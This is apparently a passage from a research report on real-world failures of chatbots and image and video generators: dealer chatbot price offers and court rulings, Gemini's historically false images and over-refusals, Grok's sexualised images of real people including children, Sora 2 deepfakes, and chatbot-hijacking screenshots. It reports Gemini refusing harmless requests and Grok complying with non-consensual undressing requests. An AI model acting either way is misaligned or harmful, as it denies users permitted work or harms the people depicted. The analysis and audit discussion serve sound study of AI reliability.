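A mistaken entry by an employee could explain the $27,162.79, but not why Quinn called a higher figure reasonable, because by Shadbolt's own account no employee had made that offer. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) attributes the confusion between the loan balance and the purchase price to the chatbot. Without the dealership's records, an outsider can't tell how much of the fault was the model's. Either way, checking Quinn's offers against the dealership's valuation would have caught a gap of over $7,000.

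### The honest customer and the trickster

In both the BMW offer and the one-dollar Tahoe offer from Watsonville, a car dealer's chatbot named an unauthorised price. Courts in Canada and other common-law countries already have rules for deciding such cases, and most of those rules are much older than chatbots.

A customer who wants to enforce a chatbot's promise needs a contract, which requires an offer and an acceptance. Courts judge both by what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood, so it matters little that a chatbot has no intentions. A company that sets up a chatbot to quote prices has arguably quoted any price a reasonable customer would take seriously.

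A customer who knows that a price is a mistake generally can't hold the seller to it, and some courts extend this to a customer who ought to have known. In 2004, for example, Singapore's High Court refused to enforce orders for laser printers that an online shop had priced at $66 instead of $3,854, because the buyers had known the price was a mistake.

A contract claim over the one-dollar Tahoe would almost certainly fail under these rules. No reasonable person would think a dealer meant to sell a new SUV for a dollar, and Chris Bakke had dictated the sentence that called the offer binding. A misrepresentation claim would fail as well, since he didn't believe the statement and lost nothing by it.

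Giacomelli was in a much better position. He asked an ordinary question, the price was high but believable, and he had no obvious way to know that he was talking to software. The Air Canada ruling, however, came from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind a court in Ontario. It also concerned misrepresentation, for which Giacomelli would have needed a loss caused by relying on the offer, and he may have had none because the dealership soon withdrew it. Jalopnik was therefore too quick to conclude from the ruling that Canadian law was on his side, and The Autopian was too quick to think that it seemed to be.

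Giacomelli would also have had trouble with contract law. A counteroffer normally ends the original offer, and Quinn had promised only that the team would consider the higher figure, so a judge could reasonably have decided that the two sides were still negotiating. Giacomelli might have lost even though he was honest. The dealership seems to have paid because of the publicity.

The case of the British shop owner whose chatbot reportedly gave an 80% discount falls between the two. The customer might have believed the first offer of 25% off, but once he had talked the chatbot up to 80%, a court could infer that he knew the owner would never agree. The result would also depend on the shop's terms, because many online shops state that no contract exists until they confirm or dispatch an order.

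### Rulings and regulators since 2024

The clearest later ruling on a chatbot's promise favoured the developer instead. In June 2025, a user in China asked an AI app about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if it turned out to be wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and can't make binding expressions of intent, and that the developer hadn't authorised the system to make promises on its behalf. It also found that the false information had not harmed the user. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the judgment to January 2026 and notes that neither side appealed.

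Rivers and the Hangzhou court started from similar premises, that a chatbot is not a legal person. Rivers held the company responsible for its chatbot's statements, while the Hangzhou court found that no one had legally made the chatbot's promise. The rulings conflict less than this suggests, because misrepresentation doesn't require the company to have intended anything, and the Chinese user would have failed Rivers's test anyway, having suffered no loss. Air Canada's chatbot was also describing the airline's own refund rules, whereas the Chinese developer ran a general-purpose app and had little control over the topics people raised.

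The Hangzhou court also gave policy reasons. It classified AI-generated content as a service, so a user has to prove the developer was at fault, and it warned that liability without fault could hold back innovation. That argument has some force for a developer whose app answers questions about everything, but less for a retailer, which knows its own returns policy and can have ordinary software display it word for word.

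Regulators have been firmer than the courts. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. It expects businesses to correct problems quickly and to have a person regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance isn't legally binding, although the consumer law behind it is.

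In Australia, the ACCC's *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025) lists misleading or deceptive conduct among the consumer risks of AI. The ACCC, which enforces the country's competition and consumer law, says it will use its existing powers where appropriate. Inside Retail says a shop's chatbot might mislead customers by promising too generous a refund or by telling them they have no right to one. FS Sustainability gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly tells a customer her warranty has expired. The maximum penalty is A$50 million, or more for companies whose gains or turnover are large enough. The ACCC's court case against Woolworths concerns its discount pricing, not its chatbot Olive.

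Companies often hope that a warning will protect them. Woolworths tells users when they open Olive that it may make mistakes, and Fullpath's chats in Watsonville carried a similar notice. Liang reports that clear, repeated warnings have helped providers defend themselves in China. Elsewhere their value is less certain. CTV News reported that a company hoping to avoid liability would need a lot of highly visible wording, and Rivers's reasoning suggests that a notice telling customers to check the same website would offer little protection. The University of Sydney commentary adds that Woolworths promotes Olive as trusted and convenient, which conflicts with telling people not to rely on it.

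Whether the company or the chatbot's developer ultimately pays is also unsettled. Lawyers in National Magazine expected a company sued over its chatbot to try to pass the claim on to the developer, who would answer that the company had trained or tested the chatbot badly. Canadian courts had not yet decided whether a developer owes anything to a customer who never bought its product. Under the CMA's approach, the business that deals with the customer is responsible first and has to recover what it can from its supplier.

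### What liability does to a company's incentives

Without liability, the customer who believed a wrong answer bears most of its cost, and the company loses only some goodwill. Liability moves that cost to the company, which can compare it with the cost of a fix. Suppose the garden shop's chatbot tells 20 customers a month that they can return goods after 90 days when the policy allows 30, and each return costs the shop $40. If the shop has to honour those answers, it loses up to $800 a month. At that rate, a $5,000 fix would pay for itself in a little over six months. If the shop can refuse the returns, it may never fix the chatbot.

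In practice the pressure is weaker, because few people sue over $40. Moffatt waited 15 months from the first refund application to the decision and recovered less than a thousand dollars. Most customers would have given up, and a company that expects this can treat an occasional award as a minor expense.

Private claims also push companies to fix some errors sooner than others. If the chatbot tells another 20 customers that they have only 14 days, some of them will keep faulty tools they could have returned. The shop saves money, and the customers may never learn they were misinformed, so nobody complains. A company that responds only to claims will correct answers that are too generous and leave those that are too strict. Regulators can look for both, and a fine based on turnover is large enough to matter even when each customer's loss is tiny.

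Liability can lead companies to give chatbots less to do instead of making them more accurate. BMW Toronto decided that only employees would present buy-back offers in future. When Ars Technica visited Air Canada's website after the ruling, the chatbot seemed to be gone. Such changes protect customers, but they make it harder to tell from case reports whether chatbots are improving. If fewer chatbots promise refunds in 2027, models may have become more reliable, or companies may have stopped letting them discuss refunds. In the second case, the failure would have lasted in practice for that use, even though there were fewer reports of it.

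## Case reports of image and video generators failing in public use

An offensive picture, unlike an unauthorised refund, may be something the company decided to allow, which makes image and video generators harder to use as evidence about the technology. A failure reflects a technical limit if the company made a competent effort to prevent the output and still couldn't, and a weak safeguard if the means of prevention existed but the company applied them badly. But some notorious pictures came from systems doing roughly what their owners' policy permitted.

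Better models and engineering can repair a weak safeguard and may reduce a technical limit, but a failure caused by company policy lasts until the company changes that policy, which it can do quickly. One way to tell these causes apart is to give the same plain request to rival products built on similar technology. If the rivals refuse, the technology evidently allows refusal. Another is to see how the output changes when the company changes its rules. The cases below concern what a picture shows and whom it depicts, because tests measure errors of anatomy, lettering and physics better than news reports do.

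### Gemini's historically false pictures

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to draw people. It paused the feature about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google published an explanation the day after the pause, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

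In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president who oversaw Google Search, traced the pictures to a safeguard. If most of the doctors in a model's training pictures are white men, a request for a doctor will usually produce a white man. Google has users all over the world and wanted people who asked for football players or a person walking a dog to see a range of people, so it tuned the feature to vary them.

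The tuning did not account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range of people. Some of these requests specify race, such as Raghavan's example of a white veterinarian with a dog. Others imply it through a place and period, as a request for Vikings does. Separately, Raghavan said the feature had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it classed them as sensitive. That would explain at least some of the cases where the feature failed to show white people.

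Gemini's safeguard failed on ordinary requests, without any manipulation by users. It distorted some pictures and blocked others. Google chose to have Gemini show a range of people but did not intend the false history that resulted, so the cause was a weak safeguard.

A tuning error is a more plausible explanation than a model with no historical knowledge, although Google had an interest in giving it because a tuning error sounds easier to fix. Few pictures of Black Nazi soldiers exist, so a model that simply reproduced its training pictures would be unlikely to draw one. Something must have pushed it away from that pattern. Raghavan did not specify whether the tuning changed the model itself or the text that Google's software added to each request. The added text would have been much quicker to correct.

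Testing a few dozen historical requests before launch would probably have exposed the problem. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, seems to have agreed. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), he called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming.

Google's first fix was a crude one that stopped the false pictures by blocking all images of people. Most users could not generate such images for about six months, until Google began restoring the feature in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3.

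Historical errors of this kind look temporary, because a model that can describe the Vikings accurately in text can also use that knowledge to determine when variety makes no sense. The problem behind the tuning is harder to fix, because when a request doesn't specify a person's appearance, the system still has to choose one, and any default will seem wrong to some users. Raghavan declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results.

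### Grok's sexualised images of real people

Google's tuning was also meant to keep Gemini from making sexually explicit images or depicting real people. Two years later, a public image generator from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, readily made sexualised pictures of real people. xAI owns the social network X, where its chatbot Grok has an account. Users can ask the account to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly.

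Fortune (2026) traces the trouble to the 2025 launch of Grok Imagine, an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December 2025, Grok began granting many requests to alter photos other people had posted. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply.

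*Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson, reported more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts. The reporters took these totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find images containing women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

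The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million it believed Grok had made. According to the group's figures in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which scales up to about three million overall. The non-profit AI Forensics had already published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images it examined, and 81% of those images showed women. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* gives the dates of the posts AI Forensics collected.

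| Estimate | Images examined | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

The estimates agree more closely than the headline totals suggest. Multiplying 53% by 81% gives about 43% of AI Forensics' images showing women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. AI Forensics collected nearly all its material before Musk's bikini picture could have had much effect. Musk seems to have greatly increased the number of requests without much changing what people asked for.

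CCDH's figure of three million images depends much more on what it counted than on random error, which is only about 30,000 either way with a sample of 20,000. CCDH counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's picture of himself would qualify. The total is therefore not a count of victims, because it includes an unknown number of images of people who had consented or who did not exist.

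CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, without counting any mistakes in judging age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the finding because 23,000 is a central estimate and CCDH's category was wider than the legal one.

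A review by the Canadian Center for Child Protection gives firmer evidence that some of the images were that serious. It identified 65 cases in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images of children, including some abuse victims already known to the police, according to The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X* (September 2026). The centre made spot checks, so 65 is a minimum and doesn't contradict the larger estimate.

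### A choice, and a safeguard that it overloaded

Grok complied when these users asked in plain words, so they did not need a jailbreak. The best evidence on the cause comes from a Reuters test, published in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. When they made the same or nearly the same requests of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused every time.

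No model can tell from a photo whether the person in it has consented, and this technical limit will probably last. A defender of xAI could point to it, but a company can avoid the problem by refusing to make such edits to any real person. Grok's rivals evidently do this, even though it annoys the few users who want a silly picture of themselves. And in Reuters' test, Grok often didn't have to judge consent from the photo, because the reporters had told it that there was none.

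Vergnolle, who studied the case under EU law, argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Her article is an opinion piece, and its claim about motive goes beyond the public evidence. Still, xAI advertised a mode for adult content, its owner joined in, and the company left the feature open to everyone for more than a week. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record traffic, though he didn't mention the images.

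The sexualised images of adults, then, resulted mainly from a choice about what to allow. X says it has zero tolerance for child sexual abuse material, and no evidence suggests that it wanted Grok to make any. But a system that undresses adults on request has to judge from each photo whether the person is an adult, and it will sometimes be wrong. Under the permissive policy, those errors could produce illegal images. If Grok had refused to undress anyone, most of them would have been harmless.

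### Whether the restrictions held

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which reduced the number of images but did not change what content was allowed. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private, and PBS also reported that the app was still generating explicit images.

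After these announcements, the Reuters reporters tested the chatbot, not the public account. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the drop could easily be chance. xAI did not answer questions about whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. Of the 24 requests that failed, only seven brought a message calling the request inappropriate. Others got no response, a generic error or a picture of somebody else, so some of the failures may not have been deliberate refusals.

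Within days, and with the model it already had, X stopped the public Grok account from producing images on the earlier scale. This suggests that the flood of images did not reflect a limit of the technology. The fix was less consistent elsewhere. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) called the new safeguards flimsy.

In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI removed the ones WIRED found. The images may be older than the restrictions, so the finding is better evidence that xAI was poor at removing existing deepfakes than of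 what Grok would still generate in June.

### What regulators did

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January, though Indonesia later lifted its ban. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January (Common Sense Media, 2026), and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. X tightened its rules as this pressure grew, but investigations that could end in fines have moved slowly.

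Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened its case on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, lists the case as open, with no finding against X. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The investigation covers X but not the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act has gaps in how it treats chatbots. Ofcom says that after it intervened in January, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, blocked the standalone service from making or showing images of real people in revealing clothes. This seems to conflict with the Reuters results, since some of those reporters were in the UK. The block may have come after their tests, or it may have worked badly. SpaceXAI has since stopped people with UK internet addresses from making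 or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools. A block limited to one country can meet the regulator's request without protecting a victim whose photo someone alters abroad.

Ofcom also found that, under certain conditions, X users who had not proved their age could see pornography that an age check should have hidden. X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. The company already had a rule, but its software failed to apply it. That is much easier to fix than a disagreement about the rule.

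In the EU, large platforms must assess the risks that their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk. The Commission had not decided the Grok case by early December 2026. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* lists a €120 million fine on X among the penalties under EU platform law, but that fine dates from December 2025 and concerned transparency.

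An EU ban on "nudifier" tools took effect in early December 2026. According to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, it covers systems that produce sexually explicit images appearing to show an identifiable person without that person's consent. Many of Grok's January pictures showed people in swimwear, and a company could argue that these are not explicit. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions will help more than enforcing existing ones.

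Clubic reports that SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

### Sora 2's borrowed faces and characters

OpenAI released Sora 2, its video generator, on 30 September 2025 with an invitation-only app for sharing the clips. Its safeguards at launch included the checks on prompts, frames and sound described in its system card. Users could use a living person's face only if that person had opted in, but they could use a fictional character unless its owner had opted out. Within days, users had filled the app with famous characters.

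On 3 October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that rights holders would get finer control, closer to the opt-in rule for faces. The original default was a policy choice, so OpenAI could change it without a better model, and it lasted less than a week as official policy. Enforcing the new policy still depended on filters that could recognise a character.

OpenAI's rules left dead people unprotected because they allowed videos of historical figures. Users made demeaning clips of Martin Luther King Jr., and in mid-October OpenAI blocked his likeness at his estate's request. It also let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask to have those figures' likenesses blocked. This left families to find the videos before they could object.

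Users also made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston. This was a clearer safeguard failure, because OpenAI's rules forbade such videos of a living person who had not opted in. In a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA on 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its protections. Without tests from before and after the change, that assurance is weak evidence of a lasting fix.

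Sora's false news videos are harder to blame on policy or carelessness than its other problems. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims that had circulated online. It produced 16 of them (80%), including one of an election official in Moldova destroying ballots. NewsGuard chose the claims and was trying to get fakes, so the figure measures how readily Sora 2 helped someone who wanted one, not how often ordinary users made or believed them.

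OpenAI could have blocked more of the 16 claims, particularly those that were already well known. But a video generator is made to show things that never happened, and the same clip of a corrupt official could belong to a drama or a hoax. The difference often lies in the caption someone adds after downloading the clip, so checks on the prompt or the frames can't detect it. Visible watermarks help only while they stay on the video. Some of this failure is therefore likely to last in principle, even if better filters greatly reduce the 80% failure rate NewsGuard found.

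OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, about six months after launch. Press reports linked the decision to the cost of computing and a shift towards other products, so the closure is poor evidence that the safeguards could not be fixed. It also prevented anyone from learning whether the October changes would have kept working over years of public use.

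## What incident counts, audits and news coverage show about frequency

People who think publicity exaggerates chatbot failures claim that some of the failures people share never happened and that the real ones are rare. Posts about two restaurant chains in spring 2026 are a good test of the first claim.

### Chipotle and McDonald's

In March 2026 people shared a screenshot that seemed to show Pepper, the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, answering a programming question. The trade outlet CX Foundation treated the screenshot as real. Its article, *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), credited the post to Nishant Hooda, chief executive of Docket, and reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. The article also lists Docket among the tools companies can use to test their chatbots. Hooda therefore had a commercial interest in the story,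 but that is not evidence that he altered the screenshot.

Sally Evans, a communications manager at Chipotle, said that someone had doctored the image and that Pepper, the company's chatbot, didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code. According to CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), she didn't answer follow-up questions about what Pepper did use or why Chipotle thought the image was fake. The apparent original poster didn't reply to the magazine either. CIO called the case unconfirmed, but its own staff got Amazon's shopping assistant to do similar off-topic work.

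Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* contradicts Chipotle, reporting that developers did get Pepper to write code, that two of them built software to send it coding questions, and that Chipotle then changed the product to stop them. This account comes mostly from the developers, one of whom said his project started as a joke.

Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top of mobile app* (2025) calls Pepper an AI chatbot, but that label doesn't show whether a language model writes the replies, as was also true of Air Canada's chatbot. Chipotle could probably settle the dispute by explaining what Pepper runs on. For now the post is disputed but not proven fake.

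The evidence for the McDonald's story is thinner. People claimed in posts that spread by April that the chain's support assistant, supposedly named Grimace, would fix computer code for free. The posts drew 1.6 million views, according to a summary on X. Fast Company noticed that the posts on Instagram all offered the same image as proof, so the reposts add no further evidence. An anonymous source familiar with the matter told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, though this is not a strong denial because the source was unnamed.

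The story kept spreading as fact anyway. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), a post on the site of the AI security vendor NeuralTrust, presents the McDonald's case as real and combines it with Chipotle's to argue that the whole industry has the weakness. The weakness does exist, as the Watsonville dealership case shows, but two doubtful cases can't establish how common it is.

Viral stories that are true can also mislead people about the cause. Woolworths' assistant Olive did talk about its mother, but according to CX Foundation, the company said this probably came from lines that people had scripted to make Olive more personable, and it has removed them. The outlet also reports that Ashley Beauchamp asked DPD's chatbot to swear and to write its rude poem. Neither story is good evidence of a model misbehaving unprompted.

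### Glue on pizza

In a single week of May 2024, Google dealt with both real AI errors and allegedly faked ones. It had just released AI Overviews to everyone in the US. These are summaries that a language model writes from web pages, and they appear with the search results. Users soon shared answers that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza to hold the cheese.

Google admitted and explained these errors in *AI Overviews*. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and few web pages discussed the question seriously. The overview relied on a satirical piece that a geological software firm had republished on its site. The glue suggestion came from a joke in a discussion forum. In both cases the model had a source but treated a joke as serious information. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum material.

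Google also complained of "a large number of faked screenshots". It said that dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Quartz and Android Authority both covered Google's response, but the same articles listed advice to a depressed user to jump off a bridge among the tool's answers.

Google suggested that people who saw such screenshots run the search themselves. This is a sensible first check, but a weak one once the company has started changing the system, because a real error that has since been fixed won't show up either. Only Google has the logs, and it had an obvious interest in the denial.

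The one rate Google gave was for violations of its content policies, which it found on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. At that rate, a billion such queries would include at most about 143 violations. But the figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it leaves out wrong answers that are neither. Google said only that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a web page at the top of the results, and it gave no accuracy figure for either.

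### How incidents get into the databases

Two public databases are meant to count AI failures more systematically. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives recent figures for both.

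| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models |
| Material | Submitted reports, largely from the media | News articles in many languages |
| Recent counts | 233 incidents in 2024, 362 in 2025 | 435 incidents in January 2026; six-month average of 326 a month |
| Known weakness | Favours English-language and prominent cases | Late articles can create duplicate entries |

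The OECD's process is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The software then classifies each article in the same way and gives the event the most common label. Another model merges entries that seem to describe the same event.

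The OECD does not check whether the articles are true, and it says the monitor probably captures only a subset of all incidents. The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A story that stays in the news for weeks could therefore be counted more than once, which would inflate the number of incidents.

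One entry in the AI Incident Database can cover a single mishap or thousands. Incident 475, about ordering errors at McDonald's automated drive-throughs, counts once whether the system got ten orders wrong or 100,000. One of its six reports, Business Insider's *TikTokers are roasting McDonald's hilarious drive-thru AI order fails* (2023), describes a handful of customers' videos. In one, a customer asked for water and a cup of ice cream, and the system brought up butter and ketchup.

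Many entries also don't involve a chatbot or image generator failing its owner. Stanford HAI's examples for 2025 include scammers who used deepfake videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and in that case the tools did what the scammers wanted. More fraud of this kind raises the count but is little evidence of whether a shop's chatbot will make up a refund.

### Why a rising count is hard to read

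The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Either more failures per use or more use could produce such a rise. If use of AI had doubled in that year, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%. Nobody has a good measure of total use, but it has clearly grown fast. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* cites figures showing that 88% of organisations have adopted AI and that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years.

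Changes in reporting can also raise the count. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, many of which had happened earlier. Atherton had been searching for cases the database had missed, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. His search improves the database but makes its trend harder to interpret. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the totals for past years keep changing.

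Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of AI news is one way to adjust for media attention. The OECD says on its incident monitor's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation by the monitor's developers, describes the rate as stable while the count rises. Either way, much of the growth in the OECD's count comes from growth in AI coverage. A falling share doesn't show that the systems have become safer, because more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it too.

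A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey comes closer to a rate, because it also counts organisations where nothing went wrong. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, but the share of those that had three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents seem to have become more frequent in the organisations that had them. The survey left out China, and respondents could report only the incidents they knew about.

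### A million conversations and a dozen screenshots

The same number of public screenshots can come from very different error rates. Suppose a company's chatbot holds a million conversations a year, and customers post a dozen screenshots of its failures. If it gets 0.1% of conversations wrong, it fails 1,000 times, and customers have posted about one failure in 83. If it gets 5% wrong, it fails 50,000 times, and they have posted about one in 4,200.

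Screenshots can't distinguish a chatbot that is wrong in 0.1% of conversations from one that is wrong in 5%, because the share of errors that people post could plausibly differ enough to produce the same number of screenshots. The expected number is N × p × s, where N is the number of conversations, p the error rate and s the share of errors that people post. An outsider sees only the number of screenshots, and even someone who knew N would need s to estimate p. That share depends on how funny the error is and how many followers the customer has.

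The company could easily find out by drawing a random sample of conversations, which outsiders can't do. If its staff checked 2,000 of them against its policies, they should find about two errors at the lower rate and about 100 at the higher one.

CIO quotes two specialists who tell companies to consider what would happen if misuse made up 5% of their chatbot traffic. Both use the figure to illustrate a risk, and neither claims to have measured it. Another analyst in the same article doubts that many people would bother misusing a company's chatbot, because they can use ChatGPT for free.

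### Audits that count the good answers too

Outsiders can audit a public chatbot by asking it a fixed set of questions and grading every reply. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the largest such audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. They graded about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

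They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged roughly 35%.

The graders worked for news organisations, which have disputes with AI companies over the use of their journalism, and "significant" is a matter of judgement. But most of the questions were ones an ordinary person might ask, and no one was trying to trick the assistants. Even the 20% figure alone is far too high for failures to be rare events magnified by publicity.

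The result applies to news, where the right answer can change overnight. Some assistants still named Francis as Pope weeks after his death. A chatbot that answers questions about one shop's returns policy has an easier task, so its error rate could be much lower.

The audit partly repeated an earlier one, published in February 2025, in which BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers to 100 questions about the news. In the BBC's portion of the later audit, the figure was 37%. The questions differed and there were only two rounds to compare, but a drop that large in about half a year supports the view that such errors are temporary. Developers have since updated the products tested in both rounds.

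NewsGuard, which tested Sora 2 with false claims, has run a similar test on chatbots repeatedly since 2024, and its results seem to point the other way. In each round, it collects 300 answers by putting ten false claims circulating online to ten leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it.

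| NewsGuard's result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

Chatbots had become almost twice as likely to repeat falsehoods, which was the headline, but also more likely to correct them, because they had stopped declining to answer. Among the answers they gave, the share that repeated the false claim rose from about 26% to 35%. That is still a deterioration, but a much smaller one, and some of it may come from the choice of claims, because the ten claims were different each time.

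As with the Sora 2 test, NewsGuard's percentages aren't everyday error rates. Two of the test's three questions push the chatbot towards the wrong answer, so the percentages combine unprovoked errors with errors made under manipulation.

Most evidence on AI customer service comes from customer surveys. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. This shows that many people leave such chats unhappy, but it doesn't give an error rate, because customers may find a chatbot useless when it correctly refuses a refund or excellent when it wrongly promises one.

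Preference surveys are even less relevant to how often chatbots fail, because people may dislike chatbots for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Fortune's *Chipotle cut 10 hours of work a week with AI, exec says* (2026) states that about 80% of consumers want a human and 40% would pay to avoid the bot, but gives no sample or method.

### Errors that nobody posts

The BBC and its partners found so many faults because journalists checked every answer. An ordinary reader will usually believe a plausible summary with a wrong date in it, so nobody takes a screenshot, writes a news story or adds the error to a database. Jake Moffatt learned that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong only because the airline refused to pay.

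Companies can miss errors too. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CIO, says most businesses track the number of conversations and their total cost, and very few can separate the cost of legitimate questions from that of irrelevant ones. He was talking about misuse, but wrong answers wouldn't show up in those figures either, because a conversation in which a chatbot confidently misstates opening hours looks like any other short, cheap one.

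The figures that companies and their suppliers publish tend to measure something other than how often chatbots fail. LivePerson's *Driving OPEX savings and exceptional CX with Pepper, the Chipotle AI bot* (2024), a chatbot vendor's advertisement for a webinar, credits Pepper with 70% "containment" and 79% "first contact resolution". Containment usually means the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a human. A customer who accepts a wrong answer and leaves counts as contained, and if she never writes again, her problem may count as resolved.

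## Tests in which people and programs attack the models

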